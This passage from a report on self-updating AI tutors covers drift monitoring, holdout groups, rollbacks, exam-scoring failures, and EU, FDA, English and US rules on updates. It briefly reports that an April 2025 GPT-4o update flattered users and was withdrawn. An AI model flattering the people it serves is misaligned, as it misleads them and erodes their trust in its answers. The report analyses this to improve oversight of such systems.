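SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the 370-week figure for the standard chart for single readings. That chart could easily miss a one-point rise for a whole school year. Raising the cusum's threshold from 2 points to 4 makes false alarms almost nine times rarer but delays detection by about four weeks. In that time, a tutor that sends 100,000 replies a week would send roughly 4,000 more faulty ones. Marking four times as many replies allows faster detection without frequent false alarms, but it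 takes more work.

More charts also mean more false alarms. A developer who watches 20 independent measures, each with a false alarm every 340 weeks, will get one about every 17 weeks, and the charts are useless if staff learn to ignore the alarms.

A fault is likely to start with an update, so the developer can give the sum a *head start* by setting it above zero. According to JMP, another maker of statistics software, a head start speeds up detection of a fault present from the beginning and has little effect otherwise. With a head start of 1 point, the sum in the example would pass the threshold in week three. If the error rate had stayed at 4%, the sum would have dropped back to zero within two weeks.

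The developer also has to adjust the settings if a language model does the marking. At the error rates published for Khan Academy's judge of maths errors, a real rise of one point would be reported as a rise of only 0.54. With an allowance of 0.5, the sum would then grow by 0.04 points a week, and the alarm would take about 50 weeks even if the judge read every conversation, which would leave almost no random variation. An allowance of 0.27 and a proportionally lower threshold would fix this.

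The baseline should stay fixed. Software that resets it to last month's average will eventually treat any lasting loss of quality as normal.

### Keeping a group on the old version

An alarm may go off because the tutor got worse or because its students or their work changed. Classes may have reached a harder topic, and Khan Academy's measures shift over the holidays even without an update. A *holdout group* is a random group of students who stay on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one. Both groups have the same topics and holidays, so the difference between them shows the effect of the update.

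In the example, the new version's error rate averaged 5.2% over four weeks. If the holdout group's rate also rose to 5.2%, the update probably isn't the cause and a rollback won't help. If it stayed at 4%, the update is the likely cause. But with 1,520 marked replies from each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points, so the 1.2-point gap could be due to chance. Staff would have to mark about 3,000 stored replies from each version to be reasonably sure.

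Students in the holdout group miss the benefits of a good update, though they also avoid the harm of a bad one. If an update raises the success rate from 60% to 62%, a holdout group that answers 5,000 questions a week will get 100 more wrong each week than it would with the update. A developer could limit each student's loss by choosing a new group each term, but this would hide effects that build up over a year. It would be wrong to withhold the correction of a known error, such as the false hint, just to measure its effect.

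*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason for a holdout. Doctors can use a risk score to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk, so fewer women with high scores develop pre-eclampsia. Software that refits the score to these outcomes will underestimate the risk for similar women later, and some may go untreated.

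A tutor that gives extra lessons to pupils it predicts will fail could make the same mistake. Suppose half of these pupils would fail without the lessons and a tenth fail with them. A refit would put their risk at 10%, and the tutor might stop the lessons. To avoid this, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose not using the score for a random group of people and refitting it only on that group. Keeping pupils on the tutor's old version wouldn't be enough if that version also gave the extra lessons.

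Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that a holdout looks ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternatives give everyone worse predictions. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total loss from their method grows no faster than the two-thirds power of the population. With eight times as many people, the loss would be about four times as large, so a large platform should be able to hold out a smaller share of its students. But their argument depends on drift. If a student model loses accuracy as slowly as knowledge tracing did on ASSISTments, a developer might need a holdout only once every few years.

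### Rolling back, and what remains

Correcting a software error can take less time than dealing with its effects. On the weekend of 8–9 March 2025, a wrongly configured setting caused the testing app for the SAT, the American university admissions test, to submit some students' answers before their time was up. According to College Board's *What Happened with the March 8–9 Weekend SAT* (2025), the error affected 8,855 students abroad and 1,231 in the United States. College Board corrected the setting at about 2 a.m. Eastern time on the Saturday, but it still had to arrange refunds and vouchers and let students reconsider whether to cancel their scores.

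For a tutor, a rollback would go roughly as follows:

1. Staff pause all self-updates, so that the software can't build on the faulty version. If the fault is dangerous, they switch off the affected feature at once.
2. They save a copy of the faulty version, its memory and its logs as evidence.
3. They choose a version to restore. The most recent earlier one may be unsafe if the decline began several updates ago.
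4. They restore every component that changed together, since an old hint rule may not work with a new list of skills.
5. They run the stored tests on the restored version, because the base model or curriculum may have changed since it was last in use.
6. They switch students over between sessions, starting with a small share if the harm is mild enough to wait.
7. They check that the error rate falls, and restart the cusum.
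8. They use the exposure log to find the pupils who need further help.

Staff shouldn't replace pupils' records with copies from before the update, because this would erase weeks of genuine work. But those records, and the pupils themselves, still carry the effects of the withdrawn version:

| What remains | Repair |
|---|---|
| Misconceptions already taught | Give affected pupils a problem that exposes the error, such as 1/2 + 1/3, and teach the topic again to those who miss it |
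| Mastery decisions already made | Re-mark stored answers if the marking was wrong, recalculate the estimates, and reopen skills that fall below the threshold |
| Memories written by the withdrawn version | Delete the false ones and anything the software derived from them |
| Grades under appeal | Have a person re-mark the original work, then notify the student and anyone who relied on the grade |

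Mastery estimates can be repaired only if the system has kept pupils' answers as well as the estimates. Suppose a refit wrongly lowered the guess rate from 0.4 to 0.2, and a pupil passed a skill after two correct answers. The withdrawn version recorded 96% mastery, but the restored one calculates 87% from the same answers. The pupil needs more practice on that skill, and perhaps a check on later skills that depend on it.

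Memories are easy to remove if each entry includes the number of the version that wrote it. Without that number, staff have to search for entries such as "this pupil prefers to see the answer first", or delete every entry written since the update and lose useful notes. Staff should also mark all answers collected under the withdrawn version, so that the next refit doesn't treat them as ordinary data.

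### Failures in deployed educational products

There seems to be no well-documented case of a tutoring system's own update harming students, though one may exist in local news or company records. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update from a product that pupils use, but its published accounts of the episode don't discuss pupils. Failures in exam scoring are better documented. None of the reports below attributes the error to a self-update, but they show how automated faults go unnoticed and what their consequences are.

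The case closest to a bad refit happened in Mississippi in 2024. Our Tupelo, a local news site, reports that a testing company, NWEA, scored most of the state's spring tests incorrectly because of "faulty item parameters", which led to wrong boundaries between achievement levels. State officials noticed a dip in the scores but couldn't confirm an error. School districts received the results on 17 June, and many could tell something was wrong because they could look at individual students. The state confirmed the error by 2 July and voted on 18 July to end NWEA's contract. Twelve students became eligible to graduate after the rescoring and did so that summer.

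In 2025 a teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, caught a much rarer fault. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that automated scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's tests. In mid-July the teacher noticed scores that didn't match the students' work. A district official re-marked one essay from zero to six out of seven. The state blamed a "technical issue", which was resolved by early August.

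People had also marked 10% of the Massachusetts essays as a check. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores. The report doesn't explain why the check missed the problem, but a fault in 0.2% of essays would barely change the average agreement between human and machine. Reviewing each large disagreement would have been a better check.

Two faults in the automated marking of IELTS, an English test used for visas and university admission, lasted much longer. *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* (Camden, 2026) describes answer keys in the wrong order and correct answers that got no marks because of accents or umlauts. The errors went undetected from 24 August 2023 to September 2025 (The PIE News, 2026). *Cambridge English fined £875k for incorrect results due to marking errors* (Burns, 2026) reports that they were discovered only during a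 system update.

About 1.2% of nearly 7.8 million tests contained marking errors, and 62,794 people had a result changed. Cambridge English spent more than £6 million on refunds and other remedies, and paid an £875,000 fine. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, criticised Cambridge English's monitoring and error detection. A drift alarm might have missed the faults if they were already present when the baseline was set. Sending test answers with known marks, including some with accents, through the whole system each day would have been more likely to catch them.

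Corrections can also take something away from students. Camden reports that Cambridge English raised 20,602 overall IELTS scores and lowered 1,115. By contrast, *Pearson Testing Mistakes Allow 10 Students to Get High School Diplomas* (Gewertz, 2017) reports that Mississippi officials in 2017 let ten students keep diplomas they had received because of one extra point on a history test. Wrongly failing students can be harder to forgive. *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* (Bowman, 2000) reports that Minnesota wrongly told 7,930 students they had failed a mathematics test, and denied diplomas to 54 of them. When a tutor reopens a practice skill, the pupil loses only a few minutes, so corrections can reasonably go both ways. A school should decide before any error occurs whether it would lower a final grade that a pupil has already relied on.

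The lack of similar reports about tutors is weak evidence that their updates are safe. A bad hint, unlike an exam, produces no official result that a student can appeal. Students may also not notice the harm, as with GPT Base in the Turkish trial, and companies withdraw products without public reports. Learning Data Insights, a research firm, interviewed 22 people who work on educational technology. Several teams said they had paused or rolled back AI pilots because checking the generated material took longer than writing it by hand, not because it had harmed students. The firm's summary doesn't name the products, so a school in one of those pilots couldn't learn from it that the pilot had been paused or rolled back.

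## What law and regulators require of systems that change

A company that moves its tutor to a new language model, or removes a false hint from it, often has no specific legal duty to tell schools. This will begin to change in the European Union in December 2027, when the main requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, start to apply to many tutors. The Act also has explicit rules for systems that keep changing after release.

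### Which tutors the EU AI Act covers

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that put a system in this class. The entry on education covers deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating what students have learned, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluation counts even if its purpose is to "steer the learning process". That describes a tutor that estimates mastery and then chooses the next problem, at least when a school uses it. An app a parent buys for home use may not be covered, because the entry refers to people in educational institutions.

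Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only prepare material for a person's assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from their personal data, which a student model seems to do. Modulos, which sells compliance software, interprets the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that any system that follows a learner's progress over time is presumed to be profiling. The company benefits from a broad interpretation, but this one fits the Act's wording. A chatbot that explains fractions and keeps no record of the pupil is more likely to avoid the high-risk category.

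A company probably can't avoid the rules by splitting its tutor into parts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the draft guidelines, components that jointly influence a decision about a person count as one system. The teaching policy and the base model would therefore be high-risk along with the student model. Having a teacher check the results doesn't change the classification either, since human oversight is already required for high-risk systems.

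These details could still change. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months late. In early September they were still a draft with no formal timetable for adoption, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, and even the final version won't bind the courts. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial. These had not appeared by June, when the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) published its analysis of the question, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

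The high-risk rules for education were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, attributes the difficulties in applying the Act to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, which covers quality management.

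The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin in December 2027, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include tutors for state schools, must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives companies a reason to release a tutor before the rules begin and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would help pupils.

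### When an update needs a new assessment

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider also declares that the system conforms, adds the CE mark and registers it in an EU database. An outside body assesses some systems, but Article 43(2) leaves the assessment of those in the education entry to the provider.

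A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, which Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A change to such a system and its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation.

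A company can therefore make room for later updates by describing them at the start. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because a broad assessment reduces the need for later ones. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series. They have an interest in light rules, though the views are the author's own.) The paper's main example is software that ranks job applicants. Its provider or user might retrain it on the latest year of applications, adjust its scoring weights or swap its language model, and CERRE treats all of these as open questions. Similar changes to a tutor must be open questions too.

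The refit that raises a guess rate from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the practice of every pupil who makes no mistakes. If the company's documentation provided for a monthly refit and kept the rate between 0.1 and 0.3, a rate of 0.4 would be outside the plan. The company would then have to ask whether the change affects compliance, for example by making the tutor less accurate for some groups of pupils. A new rate of 0.25 would be a planned change and wouldn't need a new assessment. If the documentation never mentioned refits, the company would have to ask about compliance even for a rate of 0.25.

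The Act doesn't limit how wide a planned range may be. A company could try to allow any guess rate from 0 to 1, but the exception requires it to determine the tutor's later performance in advance, and with a range that wide it would have determined almost nothing.

A new base model is harder to plan for, because nobody can describe in 2027 how a model released in 2029 will behave. The exception for learning systems doesn't obviously help, since a tutor hasn't learned anything when its developer replaces the model. The company would have to argue under Article 3(23) that it had foreseen the replacement. A mention of "future models" would be weak support for that argument. Minimum scores for marking accuracy and for withholding answers would be stronger support, although the tests would cover only part of the model's behaviour.

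The company that supplies the tutor's model can also change the model while keeping its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The tutor's developer remains responsible for the tutor, so Article 25(4) requires component suppliers to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. Developers could use these agreements to require notice of changes or a fixed version of the model.

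A new grading function is the clearest of the three cases. If the company assessed its tutor as a practice tool and then lets it award marks that count towards a school report, the company has changed the tutor's intended purpose, which is a substantial modification even if the code hardly changes. Using the marks to decide which level of course a pupil may enter would add another of the listed education uses, and CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, however, the company could reuse tests of anything the change doesn't affect.

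Data Protection Report warns that an organisation that uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose can become a provider, with all the duties this involves. A school that sets up an ordinary chatbot to mark coursework could therefore become one. CERRE describes a milder case, in which university teachers use a chatbot to write exercises and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand. It is unclear whether this counts as high-risk use.

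Judging each update separately can miss effects on other software. In CERRE's hospital example, one program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, so the update doesn't count as substantial, but the second program now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it with. A school could have the same problem if another company's dashboard uses the tutor's mastery estimates to pick pupils for extra help. Refitting the tutor could change which pupils the dashboard picks, although neither company had made a change that needed a new assessment.

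The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE also finds it unclear how this applies to live experiments that send some users an updated version. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows real-world tests before release if, among other conditions, the national authority approves the plan and, as a rule, participants give informed consent. A substantially modified tutor counts as a new system, so a two-week trial of it on pupils would probably have to meet these conditions, while a trial of a planned change to a tutor already on the market probably wouldn't. The difference matters to a developer like Khan Academy, which ran more than 40 experiments in five months.

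Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A developer therefore can't update a tutor to detect boredom from a pupil's face or voice. The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, so it doesn't cover a tutor that infers frustration from typed messages.

### Duties that continue between assessments

The provider of a high-risk tutor has continuing duties even if every update stays within the plan. None of the Act's five most relevant articles requires a person to approve each update.

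Article 15 requires suitable accuracy throughout a system's life. It also requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A tutor that passes pupils too early has this problem, because the data for its next refit lacks the answers that would reveal the error. The Act lets the provider choose the remedy.

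Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. A teacher who can reopen a skill that the tutor has marked as mastered has some of this power. But the article concerns the system in use, and the same teacher may not know that the guess rate changed overnight.

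Article 12 requires automatic logs, which must help to identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification. This would be difficult without recording which version was running. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, which is short for education. The IELTS marking faults lasted about two years, so a company that kept only the minimum would have lost the records of how they began.

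Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The article doesn't specify what counts as good performance for a tutor, so a company could choose to measure it by practice scores, despite the results of the Turkish trial.

Under Article 13, the instructions that come with a high-risk system must list the changes its provider has planned. A school could then see before buying a tutor that its difficulty ratings may change every night, though the article doesn't require notice of each change.

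### The change plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before manufacturers may sell them, has developed the idea of planned changes much further. Retraining a device's AI software could require a new authorisation for each significant change, which discouraged improvement. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes later changes in its original application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that approval of the application then also covers those changes. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

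A plan has three parts. The table illustrates them with two invented examples, one for software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and one for a tutor.

| Part of the plan | Stroke software | Tutor that refits its guess rates |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the changes | Retrain the software to read scans from two more types of scanner | Refit once a month, keeping each rate between 0.1 and 0.3 |
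| Protocol for making and testing them | Sources of new scans, a separate set of test scans, the minimum share of strokes to detect, the steps for release | At least 5,000 answers per skill, a test on pupils left out of the refit, a limit on extra practice, a staged release |
| Assessment of their impact | Risk of more false alarms, and how the company will control it | Effects on slow learners and on the gaming detector, and the combined effect of several refits |

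If the retrained software misses its targets, the manufacturer keeps the old version. A change that goes beyond the plan generally needs a new submission. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* notes that manufacturers should document each modification well, and that the final guidance has a new section on version control.

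Much of this would suit an AI tutor. A developer who sets the pass mark before seeing the results can't lower it afterwards to let a failing update through. The impact assessment also requires the developer to consider changes together, which might have exposed the combined effect that OpenAI believes caused the problems with its GPT-4o update. The description has to be specific, so "the tutor will improve its hints" wouldn't be enough.

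The greatest obstacle is that educators have no agreed measure of whether a hint worked. In medicine, doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had a stroke, so a reviewer can compare the software's answers with the truth. Two versions of a tutor can rank differently depending on whether they are judged by students' answers to the next question, a delayed test or an end-of-year exam, and a company that writes its own plan can choose whichever measure is easiest to pass. A plan for a tutor would therefore need a measure that someone other than the company had accepted, preferably one that includes questions students answer later without help.

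Tutors also have no equivalent of the FDA. In the EU, the company itself assesses a high-risk tutor and so, in effect, approves its own change plan. National authorities can demand the documents and order corrections later, but pupils may have used the updated tutor for months by then. Both the EU and the FDA let a company make planned changes without a new assessment, but only the FDA has an outside expert read the plan first.

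Conversational tutors also do far more things than most medical software. The stroke program answers one question about one kind of image. A tutor that can discuss any problem in a mathematics course has so many possible replies that no one could list all the ways a new base model might change them. A change plan would work best for parts with a narrow job and a measurable result, such as guess rates and difficulty ratings.

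### England's standards and tutoring programme

England has no comparable law on AI in schools. Its main document is *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for suppliers that the Department for Education published in January 2025 and greatly expanded a year later. The standards have no legal force of their own, though they overlap with laws on data protection and equality.

Under the standards, suppliers should "sufficiently test new versions or models of the product" before release, review the product's stated purpose when they add features, and say if its uses have changed. They should also install bug fixes and updates promptly and prevent unauthorised modifications. A supplier could find it difficult to be both prompt and thorough, and the standards don't specify how much testing is sufficient. They also don't cover automatic updates, rollback, or who should approve a change.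 The rule on unauthorised modifications seems aimed at users who tamper with a product, and it doesn't specify whether a change the software makes to itself is authorised.

The standards are more useful as a list of things to test. Under them, products shouldn't flatter pupils or give final answers by default, and should show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. Products should also report how often each pupil asks the software to do the thinking. A developer could test every new version against these requirements, and the test for flattery might well have caught the fault in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

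Some of these rules would also limit what a tutor may learn. AdaTutor, trained on simulated students, learned to open with a worked example about 80% of the time. Under England's standards, products should not provide complete worked examples by default, except in cases such as reviewing earlier material. A self-updating tutor that adopted the same strategy would break those standards, even if good evidence supported it. The rule may be too strict for beginners, but results from simulated students don't justify overruling a national standard, and the department says its list may change as research develops.

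The rules on data could restrict updates further. Suppliers shouldn't collect pupils' inputs for commercial purposes, including training models and improving products, without permission from the copyright owner, or from a parent if the pupil is under 18. A tutor like AXIS, which reuses explanations written by learners, would clearly need permission. A refit uses only a record of right and wrong answers, which copyright is unlikely to protect, but the standard refers broadly to "inputs" and so may cover that record too. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* shows that the department is still collecting examples of what the standards mean in practice, and a refit would be a good one to add.

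The government is also paying for new AI tutors. In January 2026, the Department for Education's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* promised tools for schools by the end of 2027. In April, the department's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* offered up to eight suppliers £300,000 each to develop tutors in English, maths, science and languages for pupils in Years 9 and 10, and to test them in schools under teachers' supervision. The products must meet the safety standards, and suppliers may not train AI models on pupils' work without parental permission.

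For updates, the most important part of the programme is a set of national benchmarks that a government team is developing with hundreds of teachers. The teachers write sample classroom interactions and scoring criteria so that officials can quickly assess new models as they appear. England could then have a shared test for new base models that their suppliers didn't write, which neither the EU nor the US has. But the benchmarks are meant to check whether a tool is accurate, safe and suitable for a pupil's age, not whether pupils learn from it. Stored examples also miss a lot, as Khan Academy's did, and suppliers could tune their products to the examples if they became public.

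Neither announcement covers what happens when a supplier changes a tutor after its trial. A product that did well in 2026 could reach schools nationally in 2027 with a different base model. The trial would then be evidence only about the old version, unless someone compared the two.

### Children's data in the United States

No US federal agency reviews AI tutors before release. The laws that affect their updates are mostly privacy laws, which matter because a self-updating tutor usually learns from pupils' answers.

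The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. When the FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025, it stated that giving children's data to another company to train AI is not integral to a service, so it needs separate parental consent. A developer would need that consent to pass children's conversations to its model supplier for training. If it refits its own student model, it isn't disclosing data to anyone, but it still has to show that the refit serves the school, which is easier if the same pupils benefit.

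A company that breaks these rules can be fined and made to delete its updates. In 2022 the FTC reached a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app for children. The company had to destroy any algorithms it had derived from unlawfully collected data. To comply with such an order, a tutor's developer would need a record of which students' answers had gone into each version. Without that record, a developer that had updated its tutor nightly for a year might have to discard the whole student model.

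The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) generally requires schools that receive federal education money to get consent from a parent, or from an adult student, before disclosing identifiable education records. Under a common exception, a software company can receive records without consent as a "school official" if it does work the school's staff would otherwise do, stays under the school's direct control in handling the records, and uses them only for the agreed purpose. Refitting a district's tutoring system on answers from that district's pupils probably qualifies, but pooling identifiable records from many districts to train a model for sale probably doesn't. FERPA doesn't restrict properly anonymised data, but conversations are difficult to anonymise because pupils mention friends, teachers and events at home.

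State laws differ on whether a company may use pupils' data to improve its tutor. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, passed in 2014, bans selling pupils' information and using it for targeted advertising, but allows a company to use it to improve its own service. New York bars companies from using pupils' identifiable data for commercial purposes, which its regulations define to include developing or improving products for students. Read literally, New York's rule could forbid a refit that California allows. A company with one tutor for the whole country might respond by leaving New York's pupils out of the data. The tutor would then fit them less well if they differed from pupils elsewhere, so a rule meant to protect them could give them worse teaching. It would be better to remove names and other identifying details first, which is feasible for records of right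 and wrong answers.

All these laws govern the data that go into an update. A developer could comply with every one and still release a version that teaches badly, because none requires a test of what pupils learn.

### Disputes over AI in schools in late 2026

Some school districts are restricting AI tools rather than waiting for better rules. *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, a December 2026 EdSurge article by Keierleber, reports that the two largest districts acted in September. New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that pupils use directly in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced restrictions for pupils of all ages. A moratorium prevents harm from bad updates, but it also stops pupils from using tutors that help them, and it produces no evidence about which tutors help.

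A week later, Microsoft accepted ten principles written by the American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union. Districts can make them legally enforceable by adding them to their contracts with the company. The principles ban the use of student or teacher data to train AI models and prohibit chatbots designed to create emotional attachment. Microsoft must also report data breaches within 72 hours, and a district can end its contract and seek damages if the company breaks the terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since accepted the principles too. By December, about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts had expressed interest in adding them to their Microsoft contracts.

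The ban on training would remove much of the legal uncertainty about pupils' data. It would also stop a company from retraining a language model on children's conversations, which the evidence on self-training agents gives good reason to avoid. But depending on how a contract defines an AI model, the ban could prevent the company from correcting an inaccurate guess rate. It could also push developers towards simulated students, which raise no privacy concerns but are a poor guide to how children learn.

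None of the principles that Keierleber lists gives a district a say when a company replaces its base model. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigns for a moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" because they don't adequately address the effects of AI on learning and well-being. Her criticism seems too harsh on the privacy terms, which districts can enforce in court, but she is right that promises about data don't commit a company to anything about teaching.

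Google's dispute with schools is more directly about who controls a change. Los Angeles school officials disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. Google then said that districts that opted out of its AI features would lose access to its search engine. In December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. Similarly, a school whose AI tutor gained an unwanted feature might have to accept the update or give up the tutor, unless its contract let it stay on the old version.

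## Which updates to allow and who should approve them

Even if a contract let schools refuse updates, they would still have to decide which ones to refuse. People could make every change themselves, let the software change itself within limits, or let it improve continuously. There are reasonable arguments for each approach, and each suits some parts of a tutor better than others.

### People make every change

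Baker (2016), in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, makes the case for relying on people. Researchers had spent decades building tutors that could respond to boredom or learn how to teach, yet the most widely used tutors were among the simplest. ASSISTments, for example, gave fixed hints and let students move on after three correct answers in a row. Its designers improved it by running hundreds of experiments and analysing the results themselves. Baker suggests that this may be a better route than cleverer software, for three reasons:

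1. Automated responses are expensive to build. He spent several months on an on-screen character that reacted when students gamed the system, and it worked in only a few lessons.
2. They are brittle. Software has little chance of noticing that its model of a student is plainly wrong, or that the student has started to cry. Students also learn to get around it.
3. Students change. In 1995 a researcher found Pittsburgh pupils so keen on a tutor that they came in outside class hours to use it, which no longer seems common in American classrooms. Someone has to keep checking that an automated response still works.

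These arguments are mainly about how a tutor responds to one student, but they also apply to self-updates, because software that misreads a student during a lesson will probably misread the same student's data when it revises its rules.

The first reason is weaker than it was in 2016, because a language model can write a new hint in seconds. But checking the hint is still slow, and teachers rejected many VeriMath questions that had passed automatic checks. Baker also concedes that none of the problems is insurmountable and that people vary in ability too.

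The best objection is that people are too slow. A company that adds a thousand exercises a month can't expect its staff to estimate each one's difficulty well, and a poor first guess will affect students until someone corrects it. Each day's answers add a lot of information about new exercises, so frequent updates are useful there. The objection is much weaker for the student model. On ASSISTments, refitting knowledge tracing after a year improved its predictions only slightly, so one engineer refitting it annually would get most of the benefit.

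### The software changes itself within fixed limits

One position is that people need only approve a range, within which a tutoring system may update itself without further approval. Nobody seems to have set this out in full for tutoring systems, but parts of it appear in the FDA's predetermined change plans and in Doroudi and colleagues' advice to let theories of learning restrict what an algorithm may choose. The argument would be that some useful changes are too frequent for people to approve individually, that software can reliably check whether a number is inside a range, and that a small enough change can do only a little harm before someone notices.

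The claim about small changes is the doubtful one. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, a student who made no mistakes needed two correct answers at a guess rate of 0.2. The student still needs two at 0.23 but three at 0.24, which is 50% more practice. A further rise to 0.30 makes no difference to that student. Limiting changes to the parameter is therefore a poor way to limit the effect on students. Small changes also add up. A limit of 0.05 a month would let the guess rate double from 0.2 to 0.4 in four months.

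The best reply is to limit the effect instead, measured from a fixed version. Before each refit, the software could replay last term's answers, count how many problems students would have had to do, and stop if the figure for any group had moved by more than 10% since September. It would have to estimate the missing answers for students who stopped early. This works for numbers whose effects the software can calculate in advance, but not for hints, because nobody can calculate how children will understand them. It also won't reveal damage to a component nobody thought to check, such as the gaming detector.

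### The system improves continuously

According to Baker, early advocates such as O'Shea and Beck expected tutoring systems to analyze what worked, and when, and to improve themselves over time. They probably reasoned that every student's answers are evidence about teaching, that software can compare far more alternatives than people can, and that each week an improvement is delayed, students get worse teaching than they could have.

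All of this is plausible, but continuous improvement also requires software that can distinguish better teaching from worse. PROTO-TEG learned conditions for using five of its strategies, but its students did no better. In the Turkish trial, the chatbot that lowered exam results had raised practice scores.

Baker gives another reason for doubt, Campbell's law, which is that an indicator loses its value once people act on it. Knowledge-tracing estimates can predict students' later test scores when a tutor only records them, but Corbett and Bhatnagar found in 1997 that they stopped doing so once a tutor used them to decide when students could move on. This may be partly because, if everyone practises until the estimate reaches 95%, the estimates are all nearly the same and can't distinguish one student from another. Whatever the cause, a tutor that works to raise this number can't also use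 it to check that students have learned.

A defender of self-updating software would answer that it should use a better measure, such as how well students answer without help some weeks later. This is convincing for vocabulary, where learned policies have usually done better, so continuous improvement seems defensible there. In school mathematics, if each result takes three weeks to arrive, the software can make only about twelve successive updates in a 36-week year. A person could review each one without much delay, unless the software ran many trials at once.

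### Consent to experiments

All three positions depend on experiments with real students, and it is unclear when a company needs permission for one. In spring 2017 the publisher Pearson tested encouraging messages in MyLab Programming, software for introductory computing courses, on 9,298 students at 165 American colleges. As Education Week (2018) reported, Pearson randomly assigned colleges to different versions and asked neither the colleges nor the students for consent. In one version, students read that success takes hours of practice. In another, they read, for example, that some students had tried a question 26 times. Students who saw no messages attempted 212 problems, compared with 174 and 156 in the two groups that saw messages. But students who saw the messages about practice completed more of the problems they started.

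*Pearson Tests Growth-Mindset Messages in Software* (Herold, 2018) reports that Pearson defended the test as product improvement. The company said it had collected no personally identifiable information on individual students, and that federal guidelines don't require consent for research on "normal educational practice". Ben Williamson, who studies data in education, worried that students might not know about such "low-level psychological experimentation". Pearson's share price fell noticeably, which may have taught other companies not to share their results. If Pearson had given everyone the messages about practice without testing them, there would probably have been no dispute, and students might have attempted 18% fewer problems without anyone knowing why.

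Meyer (2015) argued that it is sometimes more ethical to run a test without consent than to impose an untested choice on everyone. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) measured how people react to each option. In 16 studies with 5,873 participants, each person judged a decision to adopt policy A, to adopt policy B, or to compare them in a randomised experiment. In a scenario about teachers' well-being, 12% objected to one policy, 28% to the other and 32% to the experiment. In the four studies where the researchers coded participants' comments, 18% of those judging an experiment complained about the lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those judging a policy, although the descriptions didn't mention consent in either case.

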